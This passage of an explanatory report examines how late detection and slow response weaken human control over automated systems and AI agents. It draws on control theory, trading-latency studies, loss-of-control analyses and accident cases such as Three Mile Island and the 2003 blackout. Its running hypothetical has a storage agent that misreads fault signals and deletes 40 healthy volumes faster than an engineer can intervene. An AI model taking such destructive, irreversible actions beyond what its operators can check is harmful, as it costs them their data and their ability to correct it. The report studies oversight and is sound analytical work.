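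The relationship becomes more complicated when two users rely on rival processes. Suppose a clinic's purchasing agent and a vaccine wholesaler's sales agent agree on a contract in two seconds, and the people on both sides read it an hour later. Each person learns of the contract after both her own agent and the other side's. If the clinic's agent has misread how many doses the clinic needs, the wholesaler has no obvious reason to let the clinic withdraw, so how long the clinic has to respond depends partly on a party with opposing interests.

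The clinic's manager could close the gap by making her agent wait for her approval. But if vaccines are scarce, the wholesaler's agent may sell them to a faster buyer before she responds. Stocker and Lehr raise the possibility of an arms race between buying and selling bots, which would favour those with more computing power, data and skill. Under such pressure, users may accept a gap they could easily close.

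### How lateness differs from asymmetric understanding

Brunnermeier's main argument is that AI may create a deeper asymmetry than the ones economists usually study. Two traders may disagree about the next change in interest rates because they have seen different data, but each understands what the other means by a rate rise. An AI agent, however, may act on concepts that people cannot translate into their own. Brunnermeier uses the term *asymmetric understanding* for a situation in which the agent can anticipate how people will respond, but their best account of the agent is systematically wrong.

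Under his definition, someone understands a phenomenon, relative to a particular question, if no deeper correct explanation would change their answer to it. By this standard, people understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it decades before scientists explained its mechanism in 1971, because the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. People might similarly know enough about a black box if its effects were stable. An AI agent that adapts its behaviour is harder to understand in this way, because what people observed last month may not hold today.

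Brunnermeier's recurring example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in the second game of their match, helped by a 37th move so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. The commentators could see the whole board and knew the rules as well as anyone, but they lacked the concepts to understand the move's purpose.

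As with opacity, extra time solves the problem of lateness but does not close a gap in understanding. If the engineer could freeze her agent at second 8 and read its records for 15 minutes, she would save 39 of the 40 volumes, provided she understood the records. Brunnermeier makes the related point that a person required to authorise an AI agent's actions blindly approves those they cannot understand.

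The 37th move falls somewhere between the two. Brunnermeier writes that the asymmetry dissolved once the commentators had absorbed the move's logic. They were therefore late as well, but because they needed time to form a new concept rather than because of a slow message or a long queue. Asymmetric understanding lengthens the timeliness gap if people eventually overcome it, and keeps the gap open permanently if they never do. Brunnermeier presents a general shift to asymmetric understanding as an adverse scenario for which central banks should prepare, and describes his policy proposals as speculative. Even a thermostat can produce lateness without such a shift.

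### What a small lead is worth to traders

Financial markets provide unusually good measurements of what a temporary information asymmetry is worth. Computers record when each order arrives, sometimes to the millionth of a second, and later prices show how much a trader gained by being early.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies latency arbitrage, in which a firm profits by reacting first to news that many others can see. Suppose a firm has a standing offer to sell shares at $100.00 each in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The price of futures on the same index then jumps in Chicago, and the shares are now worth $100.05. The firm tries to cancel its outdated offer while others try to buy at the old price. Anyone who buys before the firm cancels gains five cents a share at the firm's expense.

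A trading firm can win the race to act on news without knowing anything the other firms don't. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, so one order would still come first even if every firm received the news at the same instant and had the same equipment. Budish and colleagues concluded that the market's design was at fault and proposed frequent auctions to process orders in batches.

They estimated the profits from trading the S&P 500 futures against the fund at about $75 million a year, but nobody knew how to extend the estimate to whole markets. Ordinary trading data omits the orders that came too late, so researchers could see the winner of a race but couldn't tell that there had been one. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, solved this by obtaining the complete message traffic of the London Stock Exchange for the 350 companies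 in the FTSE 350 index. The data covers nine weeks in the autumn of 2015, or 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. It includes failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the researchers could also see who lost.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 stock | 537 |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
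| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Total at stake in the world's stock markets | About $5 billion a year |

No person competes in races with margins this small. The lowest average in the reaction-time studies described earlier, 231 milliseconds, is more than 20,000 times as long as these margins. They are so small that random delays inside the exchange's computers decided about 4 percent of the races, in which the winner's message had arrived slightly after the first loser's.

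Each race is worth little, and about a fifth showed a loss one second later, but there are so many races that the sums become large. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage works like a tax of about half a basis point, or 0.005 percent, on trading, which is 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Firms that post standing offers risk trading at outdated prices, and they recover the cost by offering everyone slightly worse prices. The researchers estimate that eliminating the races would make trading 17 percent cheaper, measured by the gap between the prices investors get and the middle of the market.

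The results depend on what counts as a race. If races may last up to 3 milliseconds, their share of FTSE 100 volume rises from 22 to 44 percent. Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, a trading company's summary of the study, puts the worldwide total at $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year, and at $6.5 billion when the study's method is applied to trading in 2020. The 2020 figure accounts for growth in trading but still extrapolates from races in London in 2015.

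Between 2007 and 2013, the news company Thomson Reuters sold a small group of clients early access to the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, a survey that often moves share prices. These clients received the index at 9:54:58 in the morning, two seconds before Thomson Reuters published it. *Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examined trading in S&P 500 futures around these releases from January 2009 until the summer of 2013, when Thomson Reuters suspended the arrangement after press coverage and a review by New York's attorney general.

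In the first of the two seconds, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, compared with 87 per second on days without news. In the next second, the number fell to 398. When the news was bad, the price dropped by 10.4 basis points in the first second, or $1,040 on a $1 million position, and 89 percent of that drop came within the first 200 milliseconds. For the remaining 1.8 seconds, the paying clients still knew something the public did not, but the price already reflected most of it.

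People who traded after 9:55:00 therefore traded at prices that had fully adjusted. Hu and colleagues also argue that the early release made the market work better. They compared the Michigan index with the Institute for Supply Management's survey of service businesses, which everyone received at once. After a typical surprise in that survey, the price moved by 8.45 basis points in the first second and by another 3.07 over the next four. After a typical surprise in the Michigan index, it moved by 8.26 basis points in the first second, with no significant change after that. Once Thomson Reuters suspended the early release, prices began to drift after the first second for the Michigan index as well. This change makes it less likely that some other difference between the two surveys explains the result.

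The early release still cost some traders money. *Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied individual shares on the Nasdaq exchange and found that fast traders made substantial profits by accepting other people's offers during the two seconds. The two findings are compatible, because a trader who arrived at 9:55:00 lost nothing, while one who had left an offer standing at 9:54:58 could lose to someone who had already seen the survey. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion assumes ordinary investors knew about the arrangement and stayed out of the market for those two seconds. It therefore doesn't apply to investors who had never heard of the arrangement.

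These studies show that a lead far too short for a person to notice can be worth money, and that most of its value can disappear before the lead ends. They show much less about users and their own automated processes, because the traders are rivals. A firm that loses a race has no right to a warning from the winner and no authority to stop the winner.

The studies also measure a different gap from the one between an algorithm and its owner. When an algorithm wins a race in 5 microseconds, its owner finds out long afterwards. That gap helps her win, because the algorithm would lose any race in which it waited for her approval. The data includes her profit from the race but not what her firm would lose if the algorithm malfunctioned and she found out too late.

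The losses also differ in kind. Money lost in a race goes to another trader, and firms can charge for the risk in advance because the same small loss recurs hundreds of times a day. When the storage agent deletes a healthy volume, nobody gains what the company loses. Such accidents may also be too rare and varied for anyone to estimate their cost from past cases, so the $5 billion a year doesn't indicate how much the people who supervise machines lose by finding out late.

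## How delay weakens control

A user can prevent a harm only if she responds before it is complete. Her response has three parts, which are detecting that something is wrong, deciding what to do, and acting. The basic condition for timely intervention is therefore

detection time + decision time + action time < response window.

In the storage example, the three times are 60, 840 and 30 seconds, which add up to 930 seconds. The agent deletes the last volume after 125 seconds, so the engineer would have to be more than seven times faster to save even that one.

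The delays add up, but cutting one may achieve far more than cutting another. An instant alarm would reduce the engineer's total to 870 seconds and an instant stop command would reduce it to 900, but she would lose all 40 volumes either way. An instant decision would save 12 of them. The company could also lengthen the window by slowing the agent. If the agent deleted a volume every 24 seconds instead of every 3, it would reach the last one at second 944, and the engineer would save that volume with 14 seconds to spare.

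A late response can often still prevent some of the harm, because each part of the harm has its own window in which it can be prevented. If the company had 400 volumes instead of 40, the same engineer would save 92 of them, and the other 308 would be lost.

### Where the condition comes from

People who guard buildings have long planned around response time. *Access Delay*, a chapter in a textbook on physical protection, starts from the fact that nobody can usually afford a guard at every valuable object. Something has to delay the intruder until the guards arrive, and it helps only after he has been detected, so a fence he climbs before any sensor goes off gains the guards no time. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, advised designers to work out their response time first, and then how long each layer of defence would delay an intruder. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, an American standard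 for security systems at military facilities, sets the design rule that the time from detection to response should be shorter than the time an intruder needs to do damage.

Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, applied the idea to computer networks. He recalls in Times Higher Education that he and a colleague worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw while their hosts were five hours late. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented it as a set of formulas for practitioners. The main one is

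P > D + R,

where P is the time for which the protection holds, D the time to detect an attack and R the time to react. In a later article, Schwartau argues that nobody knows how long a firewall will withstand a new attack, so the cautious assumption is that P is zero. The sum D + R then measures *exposure*, the time an attacker has to do whatever he likes.

His first example is a jewellery store with a plate glass window. The alarm detects the break-in within a second and the robbers allow two minutes for the police to arrive, so the exposure is 121 seconds. Two minutes is the low end of his figures for the police response, which add up to between two and five minutes. His second example is a company whose software detects an intruder in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes 2 minutes, getting them to where they can act takes 5, and fixing the problem takes 2, for an exposure of 9 minutes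 and 10 seconds. He adds that notification alone has taken as long as 64 hours, about the length of a weekend.

Schwartau's list doesn't include working out what is happening, which takes the storage engineer 14 minutes. He does tell companies to decide in advance how to react to each kind of alarm, and says he has seen firms come to a virtual halt during an attack because they had no such policy.

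Nuclear inspectors work with the same condition on a scale of weeks and months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its standard agreement with governments aims for "timely detection", which an advisory group first quantified in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The numbers depend on *conversion time*, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon if it had prepared everything else. The table compares the agency's estimates with the detection goals that Cochran examined.

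| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, inspectors could meet their goal and still discover the theft about three weeks after the parts were finished. Cochran found this puzzling, but he thought that matching the goal to the conversion time would not be enough, because ten days would not give the agency's staff time to report to its board and the board time to report to the UN Security Council, let alone give diplomats time to put pressure on the government. Under the basic condition, the decision and the action must fit into the same window as detection, but the goals cover only detection time.

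Late detection may still have some value here, because a government, unlike the storage agent, may decide against the attempt if it expects inspectors to discover it.

### How a late correction makes things worse

Much of control consists of repeated small corrections. Delay can weaken this kind of control even if the user meets every deadline and corrects every error she sees.

Suppose the controller in the vaccine wholesaler's cold store breaks, and the night manager runs the cooling by hand, aiming for 5 °C. The store holds its temperature until she orders cooling or heating, which takes full effect within the hour. An open door has just warmed the store to 9 °C. With current readings she would order four degrees of cooling and be finished, but her readings are an hour old.

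| Hour | Actual temperature | Reading she sees | Her order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 °C | 5 °C | None |
| 1 | 9 °C | 9 °C | Cool by 4 |
| 2 | 5 °C | 9 °C | Cool by 4 |
| 3 | 1 °C | 5 °C | None |
| 4 | 1 °C | 1 °C | Warm by 4 |
| 5 | 5 °C | 1 °C | Warm by 4 |
| 6 | 9 °C | 5 °C | None |

At hour 2, her first order has already worked, but the reading predates it, so she mistakenly repeats the order and chills the store to 1 °C. The temperature then swings between 1 °C and 9 °C for as long as she keeps acting on outdated readings. If she had stopped after the first order, the store would have stayed at 5 °C.

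She would do better to make smaller corrections. If she orders only half the change that each reading indicates, the store takes an hour longer to reach 5 °C, dips to 4 °C and then settles. If she orders more than the full change, the swings grow.

In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) lists instability as one of the drawbacks of feedback and reducing the effect of disturbances as one of the benefits. *In-Silico Proportional-Integral Moment Control of Stochastic Gene Expression* (2018) proves that when a computer regulates the activity of genes in cells, the system is stable only if the delay is below a critical value, for given controller settings. The paper explains that the controller is acting on past information instead of current information, as the night manager is.

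### The limit for a fault that grows

The cold store is a forgiving case because its temperature stays put between corrections. Some faults grow by themselves, and the larger they are the faster they grow. Let x be the size of such a fault, a its growth rate and k the strength of the correction. The correction responds to the last observed size, which is out of date by the dead time τ. Then

rate of change of x = a × x(now) − k × x(τ ago).

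Without a delay, any correction stronger than the growth (k greater than a) shrinks the fault. With a delay, the user also needs

aτ < 1.

*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves that once the delay reaches 1/a, no correction of the kind it studies works, however strong. Control theorists already knew that a particular correction can fail if it comes late enough, but according to the paper, the literature had not explicitly stated that a long enough delay makes every such correction fail.

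A fault that grows at rate a doubles every 0.693/a, so the longest tolerable delay is about 1.44 doubling times. If a fault doubles every 10 seconds, a user who is more than about 14 seconds behind cannot control it with corrections based on what she last saw.

The correction has to be at least as strong as the growth, or the fault keeps growing. But corrections chosen during the last τ seconds have not yet taken effect, and together they amount to about kτ times the fault. If that is more than the whole fault, they will overshoot, as the manager's second order did. This is roughly why, once aτ reaches 1, any correction strong enough to stop the growth will also overshoot.

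When the delay is just under the limit, the user can make only the weakest corrections. For a fault that grows at rate a and a correction of strength k, the longest tolerable delay is arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²). At that delay, the fault swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. The table applies this formula to a fault that doubles every 10 seconds.

| Strength of correction compared with growth | Longest tolerable delay | Time to halve the fault if there were no delay |
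|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 13.5 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 1.5 times | 10.9 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2 times | 8.7 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 times | 6.3 seconds | 5 seconds |

A user who is 13 seconds behind can therefore use only a correction so weak that it barely outpaces the growth, and any steady outside disturbance will leave a large, permanent error. Designers also have to allow for delays that vary and growth rates known only approximately. Johansson explains in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* that a delay limits how fast a loop can usefully react, and that forcing it to react faster can make it amplify some disturbances. A common rule of thumb is that a loop should react at least twice as fast as the fault grows. Together with the usual allowance for delay, this cuts the longest workable delay by about half, to 7 seconds for a fault that doubles every 10 seconds.

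The limit applies to faults that grow faster as they get larger, not to the storage agent, which deletes volumes at a constant rate. If an intruder's program needed 27 seconds to spread from each computer to one more, as in the CrowdStrike case, the number of infected machines would double every 27 seconds. Defenders who cleaned up machines at a rate proportional to their latest count could stop the growth only if that count was less than 39 seconds old. In practice, such growth slows when few uninfected machines remain, but by then most of the network is infected.

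A user with an off switch has an easier task, because she needs to act only once and does not have to keep a control loop stable. Delay still matters, because the fault can grow before she acts. A fault that doubles every 10 seconds is 64 times its original size after one minute and 4,096 times after two. The stability limit matters most for things that people cannot simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight or a national power grid.

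### Balancing a stick

Balancing a stick on a fingertip means controlling an unstable process. The further the stick leans, the faster it falls, and a short stick falls faster than a long one. Most people can keep a broom handle up for a while with some practice, but a pencil falls before they can react.

Engineers study the same problem using an upright pendulum. The controller has to know both how far the pendulum leans and how fast it is moving, because a pendulum that passes through the upright position at speed will fall over on the other side. *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL* (2023), a software manual, stabilises its pendulum by combining the present position with a slightly earlier one, which indicates the motion. The manual uses this delay deliberately, and it also cites research in which an added delay helped to stabilise oscillations. Old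 information is therefore useful if the controller knows how old it is and has newer information to compare it with.

For a uniform stick and a balancer who responds to both lean and speed, the theory gives a shortest possible length of

¾ × g × τ²,

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. With a delay of 231 milliseconds, the lowest average in the reaction-time studies described earlier, the shortest stick is 39 centimetres long. With 397 milliseconds, the highest average, it is 1.16 metres. An 18-centimetre pencil would require a delay of less than 160 milliseconds. Because the delay enters as a square, someone who takes twice as long to react needs a stick four times as long.

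These lengths are only a rough guide to what people can do, because pressing a button when a light appears differs from following a moving stick, and a real balancer needs some margin above the theoretical minimum. But the calculation agrees with the fact that people can balance a broom more easily than a pencil. If the stick has swung past upright by the time the hand moves to catch it, the late correction makes the stick fall faster than if the hand had stayed still.

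### Acting on predictions

The stability limit applies when the user bases her corrections on what she last saw. She can avoid it by predicting what the situation will be when her action takes effect and correcting for that instead.

The night manager could do this with a notebook. At hour 2 she sees a reading of 9 °C, but her notes show that she ordered four degrees of cooling an hour ago, and the reading is too old to include the result. She concludes that the store is now at 5 °C and correctly does nothing. Her readings are as old as before, but she has added a record of her own actions and a model of the store, in which it holds its temperature and changes by exactly as many degrees as she orders.

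The controller takes a growing fault's last observed size, projects its growth over the dead time, and subtracts the effect of corrections already on their way. With a perfect model and perfect readings, this can in theory stabilise the fault however long the dead time is.

When a user predicts a fault's current size from an old reading, errors in the prediction grow along with the fault. Suppose her last reading is 60 seconds old and she believes the fault doubles every 10 seconds, so she expects it to be 64 times as large now. If it actually doubles every 9 seconds, it is 102 times as large, and her correction is little more than 60 percent of what she needs. With a delay of 10 seconds, the same mistake would make her correction only about 7 percent too small. A small error in the reading also grows 64-fold over the minute. She also cannot use any model to detect a disturbance that began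 after the last reading, such as someone opening the cold store's door again.

Prediction therefore suits well-understood processes that are rarely disturbed by unexpected events. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) treats understanding as a general requirement for control. It relies on cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's *good regulator theorem*, which says that whoever makes the decisions in a control loop must have a good model of what they are trying to influence. The paper adds that this model must cover an intervention's future effects as well as its immediate ones.

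A storage company might predict how often its agent will misread fault signals, even if it could hardly predict a particular misreading. An engineer who stops a run because the agent errs one time in 20 is relying on a predicted error rate.

### The controller that is too slow

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to people who supervise AI. It uses a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, here a person or a team, has to keep a process within set bounds, and the analyst examines how each part of the control loop could cause the controller to fail.

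A person in charge of an AI system may be too slow to control it. If the system takes in information and acts much faster than she does, feedback may arrive too fast for her to react to, so she may have to act on predictions. But she may predict a complex and fast system poorly, and then she can neither correct its behavior in time nor anticipate it.

The manager is in a worse position if the process works against her, possibly without her knowledge. Barrett and colleagues refer to the *OODA loop*, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes its cycle faster can change the situation before the other side has finished responding to it. An adversary that can anticipate the manager's response may also alter its behaviour to defeat her forecast, which a cold store does not do.

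The method classes a control action as unsafe if someone fails to take it, takes it unnecessarily, takes it at the wrong time, continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration errors to be particularly hard to overcome where people and AI differ in speed. In their worked example, a hypothetical intelligence agency uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb plots. One error they list is the people in charge taking an inadequate agent out of service too late.

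The paper gives what it calls a preliminary list of ways to lose control, but does not estimate how likely each one is or how fast it would happen. A controller who responds too slowly is one of many entries. Another is a controller who sees in time that she should shut a system down but is unwilling to because her organisation depends on it, a problem that faster alarms would not solve.

Chin and colleagues also describe lateness at several points. In sensing, it takes the form of the *lagging indicator*, a measurement that confirms what has already happened. Their example is a political party that stops campaigning in a district because a poll showed it well ahead months ago, although a scandal has since put it behind. The poll may have been accurate when the party took it, but the party mistakenly treated it as current, much as the night manager did with her hour-old reading.

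Control can also fail at the action stage, when an intervention comes at the wrong time. A doctor may correctly prescribe antibiotics, but if the patient gets them after the infection has spread, the prescription no longer solves the problem. Unlike Wiener's ataxic patient, the doctor has the information needed to act, and the treatment fails only because it is delivered late.

A system can also check too rarely, and the quality of its staff makes no difference during the gaps. Chin and colleagues describe a guard who passes a building's entrance once every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes unobserved on each round. They also mention that in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident occurred outside those hours.

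### One intervention, one task or a whole domain

How much control a user loses by responding late depends on what she was trying to control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not guaranteed, and to achieve them reliably. Because people pursue goals at several levels, they can lose control at one level and keep it at another.

The *Titanic* is one of the paper's examples. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York, though late and without their luggage. The crew lost control of the compartments, then of the ship, and finally of getting people across the ocean alive. At each stage, factors other than the iceberg helped determine whether the loss would spread.

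A user who responds late can lose a single intervention, or control of a task or a whole domain. She loses an *intervention* when an action finishes before she can prevent it, as when the agent deletes the first volume at second 8. She loses control of a *task* when she can no longer achieve its purpose, which happens at second 125 in the storage example unless the company has copies. She loses control of a *domain* when she can no longer reliably set and achieve goals in a whole area of activity, even by changing the process or doing without it. The storage company has not lost control of its domain, because it still has its other servers, can withdraw the agent's access and can manage the next fault by hand.

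People can keep control of a domain even when they are too slow to intervene in individual events. The owner of a trading algorithm cannot intervene in a race that lasts 5 microseconds, but she still controls her business if she can see her losses at the end of each day, change the algorithm overnight and afford the worst day it could have. Conversely, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have stopped the production of any bottle and still lost the whole company.

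People can lose control without anyone else gaining it. The storage agent, for example, does not run the company after deleting the data. Chin and colleagues point out that disruption is enough for people to lose control, for instance when an organisation receives more requests at once than it can answer.

The condition for timely intervention therefore applies separately at each level, with a different window and a different response time. At the domain level, detection may mean noticing a pattern across many incidents, and action may mean hiring people or replacing software. Suppose the storage agent destroys a set of volumes once a month, and the company needs a year to replace it because nobody on staff can manage the servers by hand any more. If customers will leave after the third loss, the company has only about three months to complete the replacement, and alerting the engineer a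 minute sooner will make very little difference.

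## Cases in which operators learned too late

Investigators have reconstructed some accidents to the minute or even the second, so the condition for timely intervention can be checked against them. The five cases below come from a nuclear plant, two power grids and two episodes of automated trading. The important questions in each are what the machinery had registered and when, what the people in charge understood and when, when the harm became irreversible, and what a faster report would have changed.

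All five cases ended badly, which makes them a biased sample, because incidents in which operators learned late but no harm followed rarely get long reports. The cases can show how late information contributes to a disaster, but not how often it does.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Kemeny (1979), who led the US presidential commission that investigated it, called the initial fault small and unimportant in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed almost at once, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

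The President's Commission found that over 100 of the plant's alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and that the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that even on ordinary days, at least 52 alarms were lit.

A computer also printed the alarms on paper. *Three Mile Island*, a set of lecture slides from Hanover College, reports that the printer produced one item every four seconds and that the first 100 alarms came within two minutes. At that speed, the printer needed almost seven minutes to print them, and it fell further behind as more arrived. The commission found that the printer was at one point more than an hour behind events and that it also jammed.

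The four men who handled the first stage of the accident believed that the relief valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Another instrument suggested that the reactor system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Several other instruments had gone off their scales, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, a senior operator realised at 6:18 that the valve was open and ordered a backup valve closed.

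By then the operators probably had little time left to save the reactor, if any. NIRS reports that a water sample from the reactor showed 350 times the normal radiation, which suggests that the fuel was already failing. It also reports that part of the core collapsed at 7:45. The operators therefore had about two hours in which a correct understanding would have saved the reactor.

A faster printer would have helped the operators very little, because the alarms had already sounded in the room and a prompt list of more than 100 unranked alarms would still have left them to work out which ones mattered. A light showing the valve's true position would have helped far more, because it could have alerted them to the leak within the first minute.

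NIRS says that an operator discarded the stored alarms to clear the printer's queue, and that almost all the data from a 90-minute period disappeared. The commission, however, attributes lost information to a printer jam. If NIRS is right, clearing the queue brought the printer up to date but left a gap in the record, because each alarm recorded a separate event and later alarms could not replace the discarded ones.

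### The North American blackout, 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the company FirstEnergy, cut power to an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that sounded an alarm whenever a piece of equipment entered a problematic state, and that afternoon the software stalled. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the sequence of events. A line "trips" when protective equipment disconnects it.

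| Time | Grid and computers | People |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops working | Nobody responds |
| 14:32 | | A neighbouring company, AEP, phones about a line that tripped briefly; the operators have no alarm for it |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails too, and the system pages the IT staff | The IT staff start work but do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A first major line trips | The operators do not know |
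| 15:32 | A second major line trips | The operators do not know |
| 15:41 | A third major line trips | |
| 15:42–15:45 | | The operators begin to recognise the trouble |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line trips | The last chance to stop the blackout ends |

For about an hour and a half, the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. Their computers were still collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. Control rooms have alarms because no operator can watch thousands of measurements at once, but nothing in the system warned these operators that the alarms had stopped working. Some chart recorders in the room kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

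The IT staff had information early on that the operators needed. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw from its diagnostics that everything was running, and concluded that they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, and the alarm software was still frozen. At 15:42 an operator told them, "I think we've got something seriously sick," and they learned that the alarms were not working.

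Outsiders had been phoning in the meantime. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm that its line had tripped, the operator replied that he had received no alarm and saw no problem. A nuclear plant's operator also called three times about strange voltages. The callers were right, but the grid operators discounted their reports because they relied on an outdated picture of the system. They also rarely shared such clues with each other, and one of them sat across the hall from the rest.

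The harm became irreversible when the Sammis-Star line tripped. Trees had brought down the three earlier lines, but no tree touched this one. A *relay* is a device that measures the current and voltage on a line and disconnects the line if the readings look like a short circuit. The relay on Sammis-Star measured very high current and low voltage and disconnected the line, although it was overloaded rather than short-circuited. The power moved to other lines and overloaded them, and many of their relays reacted in the same way. By 16:12 the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands, though people could still have saved it six minutes earlier.

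Each relay acted on local readings without human input. This is normally an advantage, because a real short circuit does damage before anyone can respond. But no relay had information about the whole grid, and disconnecting one line to protect it endangered the next.

A report would probably have changed the outcome if it had come early enough. If the IT staff had called the control room at 14:54, the operators would have had 72 minutes before the Sammis-Star line tripped. They could have checked their screens by hand, although the server failures had slowed some screens from refreshing every 1 to 3 seconds to every 59 seconds. They would then have had to cut off some customers to relieve the lines. In the task force's model, cutting off 1,000 megawatts of demand before 15:41 would have kept Sammis-Star in service. Shortly before the line tripped, it would have taken 1,500 megawatts.

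By 15:45 it may already have been too late in practice. The operators had 21 minutes left, but FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control and would have had to send people out for the rest. Its operators had no simulator training for emergencies, and they never tried to disconnect anyone. The neighbouring companies were also too late. At 15:35, AEP asked for a cut in the power that traders were sending across the region. These cuts normally take 30 to 60 minutes to work, but the line AEP wanted to protect tripped after six minutes.

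### The flash crash, 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their first account, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out 12 days later. The final one followed on 30 September, nearly five months after the plunge, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

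In the final account, a fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 p.m. the firm gave the job to an algorithm that was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Heavy trading often means many buyers, so the rule was reasonable on a normal day. That afternoon, volume rose partly because fast trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, and the algorithm responded by selling faster.

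*Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the trade publication FOW, reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45. In that time, all investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders, who don't hold contracts for long, had to absorb the difference.

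The exchanges' computers recorded every trade as it happened. Firms that paid for private data feeds directly from the exchanges received prices within milliseconds, but the public feed, which combines prices from all the exchanges, fell seconds behind for many shares. The E-Mini lost more than 5 percent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, so at that average pace a price 10 seconds old was about 0.2 percent too high. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved so far, which left even fewer buyers while staff decided whether the prices were real.

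At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME futures exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had partly eased and more buyers had appeared. The price steadied and then rose. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. Many individual shares were still falling then, and a few traded for a cent.

A trade normally binds both sides as soon as it takes place, so the harm became irreversible trade by trade. The exchanges cancelled only trades more than 60 percent away from earlier prices, so an investor who panicked and sold at half price could not get the sale cancelled.

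A punctual public feed would have let more people see which prices were current, but it would not have supplied the missing buyers. The five-second pause held the price still without delivering any news. According to the regulators' report, as reproduced in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), such pauses give people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. Because an adult can read only about 20 words in five seconds, algorithms and traders already at their screens probably benefited most. The regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The price might also have steadied without the pause.

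The cause of the crash remains disputed. The regulators emphasised the fund manager's order, but by their own figures it accounted for less than half of the 80,000 contracts. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look full of sellers. He pleaded guilty the next year, but he had used the same method on many days without a crash. The regulators and the market data company Nanex also disagreed about the late data, which the regulators did not consider a primary cause but Nanex gave much more weight.

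### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, it bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, describes what went wrong.

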